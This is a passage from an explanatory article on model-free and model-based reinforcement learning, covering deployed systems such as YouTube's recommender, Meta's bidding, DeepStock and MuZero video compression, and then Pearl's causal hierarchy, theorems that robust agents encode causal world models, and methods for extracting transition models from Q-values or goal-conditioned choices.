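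These humanoid projects are research, as is *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), in which Spot ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller. They show what model-free training can do on real machines, but not what customers are using.

### Videos, advertisements and stock

Online services provide better evidence of commercial use, because companies have tested learned policies against the systems they replaced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews these tests. One of the best documented involves a policy gradient agent that YouTube engineers described in 2019. The agent picks candidate videos, and a separate model ranks them along with candidates from other systems. The agent's state is a summary of the user's watch history, and its action is one video from a catalog of about a million.

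The agent learned from logs of what other recommenders had shown, so the engineers had to correct for how often those recommenders showed each video. They multiplied each update by the probability that the new policy would show the video, divided by the probability that the old systems would show it. If the old systems showed a video 10% of the time and the new policy would show it 2% of the time, the update is scaled to a fifth of its original size.

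They also had to adapt the method to nominating several videos at once. If the agent draws K videos and gives a particular video probability π on each draw, the update for that video gets a further multiplier of

K × (1 − π)^(K−1).

YouTube set K to 16, which gives a video with a probability of 0.001 a multiplier of about 15.8 and one with a probability of 0.3 a multiplier of about 0.08. So the agent learns a lot when a video it rarely picks succeeds, and hardly anything when the video is one it would almost certainly have nominated anyway. In a live test, this second correction raised viewing time by 0.85%.

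One part of YouTube's network predicts which video the older recommenders would have shown, but the engineers needed these predictions only for the first correction. No part predicts how a user's state will change after a recommendation. The agent's reward includes the user's watching over the following hours, so training could favor videos with good later effects. However, Rawat points out that the engineers never isolated whether counting this later watching improved the results.

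Meta's advertising system keeps even less of the learning machinery after deployment. Engineers started with an existing bidding rule, a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. They collected records of about 200,000 week-long campaigns, trained a network to estimate Q-values from them, and used those estimates to improve the numbers in the formula. They then discarded the network. It's hard to see how the remaining formula could represent in detail how thousands of competing bidders respond.

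Alibaba's DeepStock decides how much stock to order for its shopping platform Tmall. As of October 2025, it covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba trained it with *deep deterministic policy gradient*, in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to choose actions with high estimated Q-values. The policy outputs a target stock level, and the system orders the difference between that target and the stock already in the warehouse or on its way.

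DeepStock's inputs include features based on expected demand, as well as upcoming promotions. The agent thus gets information about the future without having to predict it, and this information is about customers, not about the effects of its own orders. (Rawat treats the results as evidence from the company itself, not as audited figures, because the paper leaves out some details for confidentiality.)

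### Language models

Companies also use model-free methods to train language models. Rawat gives the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with PPO on tens of thousands of prompts. The rewards came from a *reward model*, a network that learned from human judgments to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It doesn't predict what happens once somebody acts on the answer. After training, the developers can deploy the language model without the reward model or PPO's critic.

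When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and the next state is that text with the chosen word added. This transition function is trivial, so learning a separate model of it would add little. The transition function is no longer trivial when the language model uses tools, because a program or website then determines what comes back.

A language model is also an odd case because, before any reinforcement learning, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Zhu notes that this writing is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it might teach the network something about both. "Model-free" describes the reinforcement learning stage, so we can infer little from the term about what the network had already learned.

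### Agents that learn a world model

MuZero, DeepMind's board game program, has an explicit world model made of three networks. The first turns an observation into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as an internal state. The second takes this vector and a possible action, and produces the next vector. The third takes a vector and outputs a value for that state and a probability for each action. MuZero looks ahead by applying the second network repeatedly, then compares the predicted futures.

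MuZero is trained to predict the reward, the value and the policy that its own search recommends. Rawat explains that training doesn't require MuZero's internal vector to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero can therefore plan very well without being able to reconstruct the positions its moves would lead to. Whether it predicts "the next state" depends on whether such a vector counts as a state.

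The Dreamer agents instead use a world model that learns to reconstruct observations, such as camera images, from its internal state. This training encourages the model to represent visible details even when they don't affect reward. The agent then trains its policy on experience simulated by the model. DreamerV3's developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it had mastered more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings, and had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

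A later design, TD-MPC2, drops the reconstruction but plans at every step. It outperformed DreamerV3 and the model-free method SAC on 104 simulated control tasks. In a separate test on 80 tasks, its average score rose from 16.0 to 70.6 as the world model grew from 1 million to 317 million parameters. Poor performance in simulation therefore can't explain why so few companies report using explicit world models.

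MuZero is the main exception in commercial use. Mandhane and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained it to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video. It made videos 6.28% smaller on average at the same measured quality. DeepMind (2022) then reported a 4% reduction in the data rate on part of YouTube's live traffic, and Google DeepMind (2023) extended the work to deciding how to group frames.

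Even in this encoder, planning seems to happen only in training. Rawat reports that MuZero ran 200 simulated continuations to choose each setting during training, but that the developers then dropped the search for speed and let the policy network choose alone. The world model helped train the policy, as in Dyna, but the finished encoder chooses its settings without looking ahead.

### Why engineers leave the model out

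Some environments are very hard to model. Tang and colleagues give slippery wheels and the contact between a robot's legs and the ground as examples. Boston Dynamics mentions a customer's site where Spot has to step over the edge of a container onto a floor that may be wet or greasy.

Rawat describes a budget hotel chain in China that wanted to set discounts but couldn't reliably estimate demand and cancellations. So it kept a running average of the revenue that had followed each discount in each situation, and usually chose the discount with the highest average. In a trial at five Shanghai hotels, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with weighted combinations of similar hotels.

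The difficulty of modelling can't fully explain why these robots are model-free, since they train in simulators, which contain models. But a simulator can be wrong in many details and still be useful for training. Engineers randomly vary the friction, terrain and motor strength, and a policy that copes with all the variations has a good chance of coping with the real floor. A planner, however, has to rely on its model's prediction for the particular floor it is on.

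Errors also build up when a model predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will get 10 steps in a row right about 90% of the time, but 50 steps only about 61% of the time. Planning can make this worse by favouring actions whose results the model overestimates. TD-MPC2 reduces the problem by predicting only a short way ahead and estimating later rewards with a learned Q-value, the central component of a model-free agent.

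Planning at each decision also takes more computation. Boston Dynamics found that evaluating many predictions in parallel used a lot of Spot's onboard computing power, which took extra time and energy. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so 200 simulations per frame would total 3.6 million, whereas a policy network needs one pass per frame.

Simulators make it easier to do without planning because they generate experience quickly. If 4,096 simulated robots walk at normal speed for an hour, together they gather about 170 days of experience. Péter Fankhauser, a co-founder of ANYbotics, says that an hour of training with thousands of simulated robots is enough to teach a robot to walk robustly. When experience is this easy to collect, developers have less reason to build a world model that makes better use of it.

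Finally, a model that predicts well may not lead to good decisions. A network that predicts camera images may use much of its capacity on moving leaves and shadows, and still predict poorly the small obstacle that will trip the robot. MuZero's training avoids this problem, but nothing in that kind of training keeps a world model accurate in situations that its current policy doesn't lead to.

Rawat's own simulation shows that a learner can have a good model and still use it poorly. A firm decides how much to produce in each of 500 periods, and its output affects the price. Several learners estimated demand from experience, and all got within 4% of the true figures. In one version of the problem, a learner that calculated the best plan from its estimates earned about 12 units less profit than a firm that knew the true figures from the start. Another learner, which used its estimates only to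 generate imagined experience for a basic policy gradient method, earned about 650 less than that firm.

### The price of leaving it out

The same simulation shows how much experience a model-free agent can need. Tabular Q-learning lost between 800 and 1,000 units. Its table had 10,000 entries, so it could try at most 5% of them in 500 decisions, and trying one entry gave it no information about the others. The planner had to estimate only a few numbers, and every observation helped. Rawat chose a problem that favors this kind of planner, so the gap would probably be smaller where nobody knows the right form of the equations.

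A company without a good simulator has to get training experience from its real business. Meta collected its bidding data by adding random variation to live bids on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks, which lowered performance by about 0.5%. It could not let an untrained agent place live bids, because even a slightly bad bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

Model-free agents also need a lot of tuning, although designers can reduce this by building in knowledge of the problem. When researchers compared training methods for DeepStock, PPO needed 32 configurations before it beat a method that trained the policy by differentiating through a simulator. PPO needed only 7 once the researchers had the policy choose a target stock level instead of an order size. This change built in a piece of standard inventory theory, so the agent didn't have to learn by trial and error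 to order less when more stock is on the way.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) list several advantages of an explicit model beyond saving experience, including easier transfer to new tasks and being able to predict what the agent will do where safety matters. They also say that accurate models of real systems can be extremely hard to learn, and that a model-based agent can perform only as well as its model allows. Zhu argues for world models because many real settings lack cheap trials and accurate simulators. Engineers who build walking robots have mostly avoided that shortage, but those who build household robots, which must deal with unfamiliar objects and people, may not be able to.

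### Does "most" hold up?

Nobody seems to have counted deployed agents, so the claim that most are model-free rests on published examples. The closest thing to a census is Rawat's summary table from March 2026, which lists 11 systems, including a two-building trial of a cooling controller and a program that designs chip layouts. Only the MuZero video system plans with a learned model. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) also mentions broad practical use of SAC and related model-free methods, but doesn't count systems.

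The 11 systems are not a representative sample. Rawat sets robotics aside, and nearly all the systems come from a few very large companies that chose to publish. Finance appears only in tests on historical data, and healthcare doesn't appear at all. Companies that use a learned world model or Q-learning without disclosing it would be missing from the table.

The answer also depends on what counts as an agent. A large majority of reinforcement learning agents with published designs are model-free, and this would probably still be true if the walking robots were added. But many machines use model predictive control without any reinforcement learning, as Spot did before its learned policy. If these count as agents too, we can't tell from published designs which kind is more common. And if we weight systems by how many people use them, language models become a large part of the total, and "model-free"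 describes only one stage of their training.

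## Is knowing which action pays a form of causal knowledge?

A Q-value contains a narrow kind of causal information, about how an action affects the agent's reward. An agent that learns one by trying the action has in effect run an experiment. A model-free agent can therefore have accurate causal information about its reward and none about the rest of the world. The accuracy depends on the experience the agent learned from, and an agent that learns from records of other people's decisions can conclude that a helpful action is harmful, or the reverse.

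### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) associates these levels with seeing, doing and imagining.

*Association* questions are about which things tend to occur together. For a drug, P(recovery | drug) is the share of people who recovered among those who took it. *Intervention* questions are about what happens when somebody changes something. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the share who would recover if doctors gave everybody the drug, including people who wouldn't normally take it. The two shares can differ a lot, for instance if the people who take the drug are sicker to begin with. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who went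 without the drug and didn't recover would have recovered with it.

Answers at one level don't generally settle questions at the next. A randomised trial can answer a question about intervention, as *3 layer causal hierarchy* notes, but not always one about what would have happened to the same people under a different treatment. Suppose a trial finds that 70% of people recover with a drug and 60% without it. The drug might help 10% of people and harm nobody, in which case a quarter of the 40% who don't recover without it would have recovered with it. Or it might cure all of that 40% but prevent recovery in another 30% who would have recovered without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases.

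### Q-values as results of experiments

Q-values belong to the level of intervention. In Pearl's notation,

Q(s,a) = average return, given state s and do(a),

with the agent following its policy after that.

An agent that learns from its own trials can estimate this by averaging what happened. Its action depends only on what it observed and perhaps on a random number, so nothing hidden from the agent can have influenced both the action and the reward. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, therefore argue that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning, where an agent learns by interacting with its environment. (Q-learning's shortcut of looking up the next value can add errors of its own if the observations leave out part of the state.)

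In the dry corridor, the robot's Q-values in cell B are 0.9 for going right and 0.729 for going left. The difference, 0.171, is a correct estimate of the effect of an intervention: how much the return rises if the robot goes right instead of left.

The agent that chose between states X and Y also correctly estimated how each action affected its reward. But those estimates would have been the same if the actions' destinations had been swapped, so they contained no information about where each action led.

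A Q-value also describes an average effect, so it doesn't explain why a particular run went well. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most common reinforcement learning algorithms assign credit by closeness in time, so the actions just before a reward get most of the credit. Whether the reward would have come without those actions is a counterfactual question, and Rehn argues that efficient learners need a causal world model to answer it. That seems right for a single run. Over many runs, though, an agent can learn which actions help even without such a model, just as GRPO can learn to favour the helpful steps by comparing enough answers.

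### Learning from other people's decisions

Suppose a hospital treated 100 patients with a mild form of a disease and 100 with a severe form, and gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Had the drug | Recovered | Went without | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. But if severity wasn't recorded, an agent that learns from the hospital's log can learn only the rates in the bottom row. It will value the drug at 0.58 and no drug at 0.72, so it will withhold the drug from everyone.

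An agent that randomises its own choices will give the drug to mild and severe cases equally often. It will find that (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% of patients recover with the drug and (80% + 40%)/2 = 60% without. It will then give the drug to everyone, and 10 more patients in every 100 will recover than under the policy from the log.

Severity is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. A longer log wouldn't help, because 200,000 patients treated in the same way would still give recovery rates of 58% and 72%. The problem comes from the data, so model-based agents are just as exposed to it. A world model trained on the same log would also predict recovery in 58% of the patients who get the drug.

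According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), a log is as good as the agent's own trials if whoever chose the actions used no information that the agent lacks. The hospital's doctors knew how ill each patient was. Adding severity to the log would fix the problem, because the agent could then learn separate values for mild and severe cases.

Recording the probability with which each patient got their treatment would also be enough. The agent could then divide each recovery by that probability, so that the few mild patients who had the drug count for more. For the drug, this gives 18/0.2 + 40/0.8 = 140 recoveries in 200 patients, or 70%. YouTube's engineers used the same principle to correct for how often older recommenders had shown each video. But they had to estimate those probabilities, so if the older systems used information about users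 that the new agent lacked, some bias would remain. Meta instead added random variation to its live bids before collecting data, which comes closer to running an experiment.

Schulte and Poupart conclude that causal modelling can help most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent typically learns from the experience of others.

### What a transition function leaves open

A transition function also describes the effects of interventions, but it covers only the agent's own actions. When a state consists of several variables, even a perfect transition function may not determine which variables influence which others.

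Imagine a controller that runs a motor with a lamp beside it. After the action "run for a minute", these are the probabilities for the next state:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Motor hot | 16% | 4% |
| Motor cool | 4% | 76% |

The lamp could be a warning light that heat switches on. The motor would then get hot 20% of the time, and the lamp would come on in 80% of those cases and 5% of the others. Or it could be a heat lamp that warms the motor. The lamp would then come on 20% of the time, and the motor would get hot in 80% of those cases and 5% of the others. Both descriptions produce the same table, so the controller could repeat this action forever without finding out which is right.

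The two cases differ when somebody forces the lamp on. If the lamp is a warning light, the motor will still get hot only 20% of the time, but if it is a heat lamp, the motor will get hot 80% of the time. If switching on the lamp were one of the controller's own actions, its transition function would include the correct probability.

Richens and colleagues point out that when one part of a state influences another within the same time step, almost any transition function is compatible with influence in either direction. A transition function still holds some causal information, partly because influence between time steps can only run forwards.

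A *causal model* supplies the missing directions. One standard kind, a *causal Bayesian network*, is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, plus the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. To predict the effect of fixing a variable, we remove the probabilities that normally govern it and keep the rest. For the warning light, the model is P(heat) × P(lamp | heat). Forcing the lamp on removes the second factor, so the motor's chance of getting hot stays at 20%.

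### Agents that adapt to changes

An agent that has to handle a stuck lamp can't treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. Suppose it must guess whether the motor is hot, without seeing the motor or the lamp, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Normally "cool" is the best guess. If somebody tells the agent that the lamp is stuck on, it should still guess "cool" if the lamp is a warning light, but "hot" if it is a heat lamp. An agent that would make the best guess in both cases must contain something that depends on which kind of lamp it has.

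*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this intuition into a theorem. Its agent makes a single decision, and the reward depends on that decision and on the environment, which is a causal Bayesian network. The environment can change through *local interventions*, which alter a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing the lamp on or flipping its state. A change can also be a mixture, where one intervention happens with probability q and another happens otherwise. The agent is told which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

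The theorem makes two main assumptions about the task. First, the decision must not influence any part of the environment that affects the reward, just as a guess about the motor doesn't heat it. Second, no single policy can be the best one in every version of the environment, because an agent with such a policy could ignore all changes to the environment.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that influences the reward, including through what the agent observes. If the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments.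 The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable might change how widely the reward varies but never its average.

The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. In the warning light example, when the lamp is forced on, the best guess is "cool", which is right 80% of the time. Suppose the lamp is instead forced on with probability q, and the motor is heated directly with probability 1 − q. Guessing "cool" then has an average reward of 0.8q, and guessing "hot" has an average reward of 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q. The best guess switches where the two are equal, at q = 0.625.

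An observer who knows the reward rule but not the machine can vary q and see that the guess switches at 0.625. The observer can then calculate that the motor stays cool with probability 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8 when the lamp is forced on. Repeating this with the lamp forced off also gives 0.8, so the lamp doesn't affect the motor. If it had been a heat lamp, the two probabilities would have been 0.2 and 0.95.

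The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect the reward, then finds their causes, and works back through the graph. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that one might expect this to work because an agent can control the reward despite disturbances only if it takes account of whatever influences the reward, whatever influences those things, and so on.

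The agent's decisions depend only on average reward, so it is still surprising that together they are enough to work out how hidden variables influence one another. Causal information about reward is therefore less separate from causal information about states than the example with X and Y suggests. An agent can have a few correct Q-values without any information about states, but an agent that chooses correctly under enough different interventions must have causal information about both reward and states.

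A Q-learner could learn this by practising its guesses under each intervention separately. Its value for "hot" with the lamp forced on would then be 0.2, the probability that the motor is hot. The theorem has more interesting implications for agents that handle changes they have never practised. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to make good decisions she needs a good idea of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases relate to the symptoms. They argue that a medical AI with the same ability would need a similarly accurate causal model.

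### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes the agent makes good decisions after interventions on every variable in the environment, a much wider range of changes than the varied friction and terrain engineers use to train walking robots. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to encode some causal information, but in a less complete model.

Even good performance across many floors may be weak evidence of causal knowledge, because one cautious gait might work well on all of them. The robot then wouldn't need to distinguish between the floors, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But if the policy infers how slippery the floor is from recent observations and adjusts its gait, there is a similar argument that it encodes something about the effects of friction.

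The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit a warning light and a heat lamp equally well, the agent can't learn which one it has, and it will make mistakes in some changed environments.

The agent also contains the model only in the sense that an observer could extract it from the agent's decisions. The agent may never use it to plan, and whether it *knows* these causal relations in the philosophical sense is a separate question. A causal Bayesian network isn't generally enough for counterfactuals, which require equations for how each variable gets its value. So even an agent that adapts perfectly is only guaranteed to reach Pearl's second level, intervention.

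### When actions change the environment

The theorem excludes decisions that influence the relevant parts of the environment, so it leaves out most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected it to hold without this restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) then proved a version in which actions can change the environment.

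Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, illustrates this with an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gets a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using the sprinkler. Using the sprinkler therefore affects the reward directly, through the penalty, and indirectly, by wetting the grass.

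The method in the workshop paper requires the observer to know more at the start, including which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how rain and the sprinkler together determine whether the grass is wet. The method can then recover how likely rain is in each month. This is awkward if we want to find out whether an agent encodes what its actions do, because the observer has to supply the direct effects of those actions.

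The method recovers more in problems with many steps. Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier decision as a variable in the environment. The observer must still know about any effects a decision has within its own time step, but the method can recover the decision's effects on the next state. It also recovers how variables influence one another within a step. These results are enough to calculate the transition function, and they include directions of influence that a transition function does not determine.

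These results assume an agent that responds optimally to every mixture of interventions on the variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan say in the workshop paper that they are working on a version for agents that are only close to optimal. The simplest form of the method also assumes that the environment follows the same rules at every step. In their example of a farm's irrigation system, applying the method only to days in the rainy season would make irrigation appear to have no effect on soil moisture, because the soil is already soaked.

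### New goals and new environments

Adapting to a new environment takes more causal information than pursuing a new goal in the old one. Richens and colleagues show in a separate theorem that an agent able to pursue enough multi-step goals must encode the transition function, but needn't encode more. Suppose the motor's controller gets goals such as "motor cool and lamp off". The transition function gives the chance of reaching each goal with the actions available. The controller can therefore plan perfectly without information about whether the lamp is a warning light or a heat lamp, though it might need that information once the lamp gets stuck.

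An agent that can adapt to all the changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem encodes a causal model, and they prove that this model is enough to find the best policy for any new goal whose reward depends on the same variables. Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. One theorem covers a single decision and the other covers many steps, although Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension brings the two settings closer together. Richens and colleagues suggest that there may be a hierarchy of agents similar to Pearl's, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

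A model whose causal arrows point the right way can also be easier to adjust after a change. Suppose the lamp is a warning light and the motor starts to overheat 50% of the time instead of 20%. A causal model needs only one new number, the rate of overheating, because the lamp still responds to heat in the same way. A model that wrongly treats the lamp as the cause needs three new numbers, because the lamp now comes on 42.5% of the time, and the motor is hot in about 94% of cases with the lamp on and 17% with it off. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) reports that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause.

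Some designers give agents an explicit causal model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that treats changes in its environment as interventions and tracks both the probable state and the probable change. A model-free policy has no such estimate to update, so it must either have learned during training how to respond to the change or learn again by trial and error.

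## When do a model-free agent's values or choices determine a model of its world?

An agent's Q-values for a single reward often fit more than one transition function. Each further reward the agent learns to pursue can rule some of these out, and with enough rewards only the true one remains. Choices contain less information than values, but they can also determine the transition function if the agent is good at a wide range of long tasks. Both results concern what an observer could work out from the agent, and the agent itself may not be able to use all of that information.

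### Adding a second reward

In the earlier example, action a led to X, action b led to Y, and collecting in either place gave a reward of 10. Both actions were worth 9, and swapping their destinations did not change these values. Now suppose the agent also learns Q-values for a second reward, which is 10 for collecting in X and 0 for collecting in Y. Its values under the two rewards are then 9 and 9 for a, and 9 and 0 for b. An observer can calculate that moving to X should be worth 9 and 9, and moving to Y 9 and 0, so a must lead to X and b to Y.

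Here the second reward would have been enough by itself. In a maze, which cells are equally distant from the goal, and so tied in value, depends on the goal. The values for several goals then work like distances from several landmarks, which together can fix a position on a map even though each alone fits many positions.

### Between a single value and a world model

The successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores the expected number of visits to each later state separately from the rewards there. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. An agent can learn these numbers much as it learns Q-values, by treating each visit to a state as a reward of 1.

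For the robot in cell B of the dry corridor, with a policy of always heading right after the first action, the expected visits are:

| Action in B | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.729 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot earns 1 each time it moves from C to the charger, so the visits to C give the same Q-values as before, 0.729 and 0.9. If the designers changed the reward to 1 for every visit to A, the robot could immediately calculate that left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0.

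An observer can work out the next cell from the table, even though the table doesn't list it. The observer takes the row for "left", subtracts the visit to B that the robot is making now, and divides by the discount factor of 0.9. This leaves 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which are the visits the robot would expect if it started from A, so "left" leads to A. According to Letcher and colleagues, earlier work had proved that this kind of inversion is possible if the numbers are exact and the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal.

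A full table of visits is too big for most real problems, so designers often use *successor features*, which predict future totals of a few features instead of visits to every state. An agent with successor features can quickly evaluate any new reward that is a weighted sum of those features, but not other rewards. If the features cover only the position of a robot's hand, for example, they can't express a reward for moving the hand at a certain speed.

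A *general value function* predicts the discounted total of any chosen signal under a chosen policy, as an ordinary value function does for reward. The signal might be bumps against the wall or readings from a light sensor. Horde, a system that Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, learned many such predictions in parallel.

The choice of signal and discount factor determines how much a general value function reveals about the world. If the signal is the reward, the function is an ordinary value function. If the discount factor is 0 and the signal is 1 when the next cell is C and 0 otherwise, the prediction for going right from B on the wet floor is 0.8, which is an entry in the transition function. A world model can therefore consist entirely of value functions, provided there are enough of them and they predict the right things.

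### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

Q-learning gets its transitions from the world and looks for Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation. *P-learning*, which Letcher and colleagues introduced in June 2026, holds the Q-values fixed and looks for the transitions. For every state s, action a and goal g, it looks for probabilities P̂ that satisfy

Σ P̂(s'|s,a) × [r(s',g) + γV(s',g)] = Q(s,a,g).

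A "goal" g is any reward function the agent takes as an input. The reward for arriving in s' is r(s',g), and V(s',g) is the value of s' under the agent's policy for that goal. The observer needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward rule, but doesn't need access to the environment. P-learning starts with a guess for P̂, calculates the left-hand side and adjusts the guess to reduce the gap.

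Suppose the guess is that action a leads to X half the time and to Y half the time. For the first reward, this guess predicts a value of 9, which matches the agent's value. For the second, it predicts 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, but the agent's value is 9. P-learning therefore raises the probability of X until it reaches 1.

Without the second reward, the guess would have stayed at 50–50, and a starting guess of 70–30 would have stayed at 70–30. Letcher and colleagues prove that when several answers fit the Q-values, the simplest version of P-learning settles on the one closest to its starting guess. Part of an extracted model might therefore come from the extraction method instead of the agent.

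### How many rewards are enough?

In a finite world without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough to determine the model. Each action leads to exactly one state, so the observer only has to find the state whose value matches, which works if no two states have the same value. If collecting gave a reward of 10 in X and 10.01 in Y, action a would have a value of 9 and action b a value of 9.009, so the observer could tell them apart.

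"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. If designers drew the reward for each state at random from a continuous range, the chance of a tie would be zero. But designers don't draw rewards at random. They often set a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is the kind that produces ties. Letcher and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the rewards.

The Q-values then have to be accurate enough to show the difference. With rewards of 10 and 10.01, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof guarantees the right answer only if the errors in the Q-values stay below about 0.0016. A trained network's errors might easily be larger than that.

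Randomness makes the problem harder, even when all the states have different values. Suppose X is worth 10, Y is worth 0 and a third state Z is worth 5. An action that leads to X or Y with equal probability has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and so does an action that always leads to Z. Under a second reward that makes Z worthless, the two actions would have different values. In general, each reward gives one equation, and each possible next state adds an unknown probability.

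Letcher and colleagues prove that the following are enough if the Q-values are exact:

| World | Rewards that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, no randomness | One, for almost all reward functions |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action, which the observer knows | N − 1, for almost all reward functions |
| Finite, at most N possible next states per action, which the observer doesn't know | 2N − 1, for almost all reward functions |
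| Finite, any randomness | As many as there are states, for almost all reward functions |
| Continuous, no randomness | A large finite number that fade smoothly with distance from the goal, or all-or-nothing goals covering the whole space |
| Continuous, with randomness | Infinitely many, covering a region or the whole space, and only if the policy is the same for every goal |

Another of their results seems to contradict the first row. For any number of states from four upwards, there is a family of worlds whose transitions can't be identified from any single reward, even by an observer who has the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

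The two results are compatible because the first applies when the observer knows that each action has only one possible next state, and so can rule out every mixture of states. Without that knowledge, a mixture of a good state and a bad one can look like a mediocre state, as with X, Y and Z. So what an agent has learned about one reward, even over many time horizons or under many policies, may not determine a model of its world. In general, the rewards have to vary for it to do so.

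### A robot arm with four goals

These theorems give little indication of how well extraction works on a trained network, because its Q-values are never exact. Letcher and colleagues tested extraction on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained the agent with PQN, a relative of DQN, to move the arm's fingertip to one of four points, one in each compass direction. The agent got a reward only when the fingertip came within 0.2 of the target, and the arm could reach ten times that distance. Four goals are far too few for the theorems about continuous worlds to apply.

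The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the transition model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012.

A likely explanation is that P-learning relies on how Q-values at neighbouring states relate, which can be right even when the values themselves are wrong. Suppose the corridor robot had wrongly learned a value of 0.5 instead of 1 for its final move. Its other Q-values would also be half the correct size, but each would still be 0.9 times the value of the next cell, so an observer would recover the same next cells. Q-learning tends to produce this consistency because it moves each value towards the agent's estimate for the state that actually came next.

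The researchers then used the extracted model to train new policies for three goals the original agent had never had: a point twice as far out as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular rotation speed for both joints. The new policies were close to optimal on all three when tested in the real simulator.

The result for speed is the most surprising, since the agent's rewards had depended only on position. But speed affects how soon the fingertip gets to a target, so an agent that estimates values well has to take it into account. For example, an arm already swinging towards the target has a higher value than a still one in the same place.

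Agents that performed better also encoded more accurate models. Across networks of different widths and depths, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98. This result comes from one task, and it doesn't show that the agents performed well because of their models, since larger networks may have improved both performance and model accuracy.

A second experiment used MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. Their extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true transitions. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But the result also means that the two models shared most of their errors, some of which might come from the extraction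 method used for both.

P-learning also needs Q-values, so it can't be applied to a policy trained without them. The theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, and the researchers haven't tested P-learning in very large finite environments.

### What choices alone reveal

Richens and colleagues extract a transition function from an agent's choices, without using Q-values. Their theorem applies to goal-conditioned agents, whose actions depend on a goal they take as input. The goals are instructions with several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". An instruction can also offer alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing either one.

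The method uses such alternatives as either-or bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot is to reach C when it goes right from B on the wet floor. The observer gives it this goal:

- Either start by going left, then try "right" from B ten times, returning to B after each try, and reach C *at most* k times.
- Or start by going right, then do the same, but reach C *more than* k times.

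The robot's first move commits it to one of the two bets, so the observer only needs to see that move. A capable agent picks the bet that is more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.8, the robot has about a 68% chance of reaching C more than 7 times in ten tries, so it should start by going right when k = 7. It has about a 62% chance of reaching C at most 8 times, so it should start by going left when k = 8. The observer raises k from 0 until the robot's choice switches at k = 8, then estimates the probability as 8/10. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives an estimate of the whole transition function.

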